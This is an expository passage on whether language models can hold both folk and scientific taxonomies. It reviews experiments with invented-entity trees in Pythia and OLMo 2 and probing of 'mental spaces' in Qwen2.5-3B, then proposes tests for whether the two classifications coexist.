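Even if people keep both an intuitive and a scientific theory, the intuitive one may not come to mind first. In *Are naïve and scientific theories accessed by reasoning processes sequentially*, Feeney and Travers tracked people's mouse cursors while they answered 200 questions. People were slower when the theories conflicted, but the intuitive theory did not affect the cursor any earlier than the scientific one. So the human evidence gives no clear reason to expect a folk grouping in a model's early layers and a scientific one in its later layers.

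Language models have no comparable delay, because they normally run the same layers for every token. But researchers can control all the text a model is given about a set of categories, which they can't do with students.

### Eight invented entities in a tree

Sobotka and colleagues took partly trained models from two families, Pythia and OLMo 2, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They continued the training on ordinary text mixed with sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely", in which "bisder" is an invented entity and "chubbles bragely" is its property. These sentences made up about 2–4% of the text for 5,000 training steps. None of them named a category. The only clue to the grouping was which entities shared properties:

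```
all eight (2 properties)
├─ A B C D (2 more)
│  ├─ A B (2 more)
│  └─ C D (2 more)
└─ E F G H (2 more)
   ├─ E F (2 more)
   └─ G H (2 more)
```

A and B therefore share six properties, A and C share four, and A and E share two. A also has a test property that training never links to B, and C to H each have a test property of their own. If the model has learned the tree, it should extend A's test property to B more readily than it extends the others. The measure is

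induction advantage = log p(A's property | B) − average of log p(other test property | B)

averaged over 12 sentence patterns, ten of which never appeared in training. If the model gave A's property a probability of 8% after B and each of the others 2%, the advantage would be the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4.

The models did extend A's property to B more strongly. This advantage disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues left the shared properties out of training, so it depended on the tree.

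They also tried to reconstruct the tree from the representations of the eight names. Their method groups the names into four pairs with the smallest possible total distance within pairs, then groups those pairs in the same way. At layer 8 of 16 in OLMo 2 1B, it recovered the tree exactly after training but not before. The result for Pythia 160M was nearly perfect. The method always produces a balanced tree, so it only had to put the names in the right places. There are 315 possible arrangements, so an exact match by chance is unlikely. The method would not suit most real animals because their family trees are lopsided.

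More training on ordinary text before the tree was introduced generally increased the induction advantage. Larger models had a smaller advantage when the amount of training on the tree was the same. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise individual facts quickly and so gain less from grouping the entities. In the Pythia family, larger models did memorise faster. The smaller advantage of larger models is weak evidence about how well today's large models group animals, because today's models are trained on far more text about animals than these models were about eight invented entities.

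### Learning a new taxonomy after an old one

In the conflict experiment, Sobotka and colleagues trained Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B on one tree and then on another. The second phase used the same eight names but regrouped them, so that A and B no longer belonged together, and gave the groups new shared properties. The models gradually stopped extending properties along the old tree. They learned the new tree, but their induction advantage on it was smaller than that of models trained directly on the new tree from the same starting point.

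Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the old taxonomy interfered with the new one because the names kept traces of their earlier grouping. That is plausible, but the old taxonomy might have faded even without a new one to compete with it. In a separate experiment, when they stopped the invented sentences and continued with ordinary text alone, both the memorised facts and the correct induction decayed within a few hundred steps.

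The weaker learning of the new tree is better evidence of interference, but the comparison models had no earlier phase of invented sentences. A further comparison with models that first learned a tree of eight different names would show whether the conflict caused the difference or whether any earlier tree would have.

The conflict experiment tested the models' inductions but did not examine their representations. If traces of the old grouping remained, a probe might detect them even after they had stopped affecting the models' answers.

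### A prompt can override the stored taxonomy

A few examples in a prompt had a faster effect than further training. Sobotka and colleagues trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on a tree that grouped A with B, then gave them prompts listing properties that fitted a different tree, which grouped A with C. As the researchers repeated the list, the models began to extend A's test property more strongly to C than to B.

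A prompt does not change a model's weights, so the grouping stored there should return when the prompt is gone. In this limited sense, a model can have two conflicting taxonomies available at once, one in its weights and one in the prompt. Researchers testing how a model groups animals should therefore avoid putting examples in their prompts, because a list of properties that whales share with tuna could create the grouping they are trying to detect.

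### When both taxonomies are in the same corpus

Forgetting the old tree did not worsen the models' predictions while they were learning the new one. In an ordinary corpus, sentences about whales' milk and about whaling fleets can appear at any point in training, so a model that forgot either kind of fact would predict some of the text less well. Sobotka and colleagues found that a model retains a taxonomy only while the data continue to support it, which suggests that a model trained on a mixed corpus could retain both.

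An entity can have all its properties from both trees without contradiction, because the new tree uses new properties. Suppose that sentences from the two trees are equally common. A shares six properties with B, its closest partner in the old tree, and six with E, its closest partner in the new one. In the other tree, each pair shares only the two most general properties. A therefore shares eight properties with B and eight with E, so neither grouping has an obvious advantage. If sentences from the old tree were three times as common, B would probably become the stronger partner. Researchers could test this by mixing sentences from both trees in every batch and varying the proportions.

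Whales have fins and produce milk, and a model can learn both facts without contradiction, so learning that whales are mammals is unlikely to erase everything that links them with fish.

A model's knowledge that crocodiles are related to birds may be more fragile because people mention the relationship less often. In preliminary runs with sparser invented sentences, Sobotka and colleagues' models failed to memorise even the facts the sentences stated. Larger models might need fewer mentions.

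Developers also train chatbots partly in sequence, usually on a large general corpus first and then on instructions and example answers. If the example answers consistently call whales mammals, the second stage could weaken the grouping of whales with fish, at least in the model's own answers. We can't estimate the size of this effect from the experiment on invented entities, because those groupings had far less support than a real model's knowledge of whales.

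Some sentences contradict each other directly, such as "whales are fish" in an old book and "whales are not fish" in a modern one. To predict both, a model has to learn which kind of text uses which classification.

### A cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting

A related experiment in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested whether models can use context to keep contradictory statements apart. A "mental space", a term from the linguist Gilles Fauconnier, is a context, such as a painting, a belief or a memory, in which something can have a different property from the one it has in reality.

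The study's main model, Qwen2.5-3B, processed short passages in which, for example, a cup was blue in reality but green in a painting. Each passage ended with another mention of the cup. At that final word, linear probes identified the real colour 96% of the time and the painted colour 94% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible colours. Passages about dreams, beliefs, the past and hypothetical situations gave similar results.

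Steele and colleagues then tried to make the model answer with the painted colour by swapping part of its representation. One method used the difference between the average representations of the two contexts. Another used distributed alignment search, which learns what to swap.

| Part swapped | Model gave the painted colour |
| --- | --- |
| One random direction | 58% |
| Difference between the averages | 58% |
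| One learned direction | 88% |
| Four learned directions | 100% |

The difference between the averages worked no better than a random direction. Without the random control, 58% might have looked like a real effect. Anyone who tries to change a model's folk or scientific grouping should therefore run the same control.

A swap that Steele and colleagues trained on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical situation, also worked on others. On a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is as good as training on the new context itself, the three models averaged between 0.71 and 0.89. The part of the representation that the swap changes may also help a model choose between "in biology" and "in everyday speech". Researchers could test this by applying the swap to prompts that contain those phrases.

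The two readable colours are only weak evidence about taxonomies, because the prompt states both and the model can retrieve them from the words "blue" and "green". When the prompt also described a bowl, probes at the word "cup" read the bowl's colours almost as well as the cup's. The cup's advantage was only 7 percentage points and disappeared after about 16 sentences of unrelated text.

A prompt saying that a dolphin is a fish to sailors and a mammal to biologists could make both labels readable by a probe, even in a model that had never encountered dolphins. To find two stored classifications, researchers would need a prompt that mentions neither classification and probes that work on animals outside the probes' training data.

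In another experiment, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen a sorting rule that sends blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. A swap trained to change the colour Qwen reported did so every time but never changed who received the object. A different swap changed the recipient every time and the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, another small model, where the swap trained on the colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

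A model might use one part of its representation to label a dolphin and another to infer that dolphins suckle their young. If so, an intervention that changes the label from "mammal" to "fish" would leave the rest of the taxonomy unchanged.

### Testing the effect of framing

Shtulman and Lombrozo cite research in which people switched between scientific and supernatural explanations depending on the setting, such as a hospital or a church. A comparable test for a model would put a phrase such as "to a biologist" or "on a menu" before an animal's name and measure whether the name's representation moves towards those of fish or mammals. The phrase must come first because the models discussed here compute a word's representation only from that word and the ones before it.

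A phrase like "on a menu" may make the model associate every animal more strongly with words for food, including "salmon" and "tuna", so the test should compare dolphins with animals whose classification isn't in dispute. If the fish score were 0.9 higher after "on a menu" than after "to a biologist" for dolphins, but 0.6 higher for cows, the extra 0.3 would be some evidence that the framing affects how the model groups dolphins.

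The frame "to a sailor" might work better than "on a menu", since few menus include dolphin, but it could lead a model to group dolphins with fish just because both live in the sea. Cows would then be a poor comparison, and seabirds would help to separate the effect of habitat from that of resembling a fish. Researchers should also try several wordings of each frame, because BERT changed its category for the whale when the prompt switched from singular to plural.

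### What would show coexistence

To show that a model has both a folk and a scientific classification, researchers would need to find a direction for each classification that correctly predicts the groups of held-out animals. The prompts should state neither one, and the animals should include seabirds as well as whales and fish.

Researchers would also need to change each classification without changing the other. It isn't enough to do this for the probe scores. Suppose that the folk direction u and the scientific direction w both have length 1, and that their cosine similarity is c. Moving a representation along

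w − c u

changes the folk score by c − c = 0 and the scientific score by 1 − c². If c is 0.8, the scientific score still changes by 0.36. One score can therefore always change without the other unless the directions are parallel, even if the model uses neither of them. The important test is whether the model's answers change separately.

Context should also determine which classification the model uses. If the two coexist, a model's answers about whether a dolphin belongs with a tuna or a cow should follow this pattern:

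| Change to the representation | To a sailor, which is it more like? | Which is it more closely related to? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | tuna | cow |
| Reverse the folk direction | cow | cow |
| Reverse the scientific direction | tuna | tuna |

If both answers depend on a single blended property, reversing either direction should tend to change both answers. We would expect this result if category and resemblance are as entangled as Rodriguez and colleagues suggest. The test would need many animals, random directions for comparison, and questions about inferences as well as labels. Researchers could also check whether context selects the classification by changing only the sentence before the question.

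The same design would work for the crocodile, with a lizard in place of the tuna and a pigeon in place of the cow. A model could easily pass the test for dolphins and fail it for crocodiles, since the mammal grouping helps it predict much more of what people write than the grouping of crocodiles with birds does.
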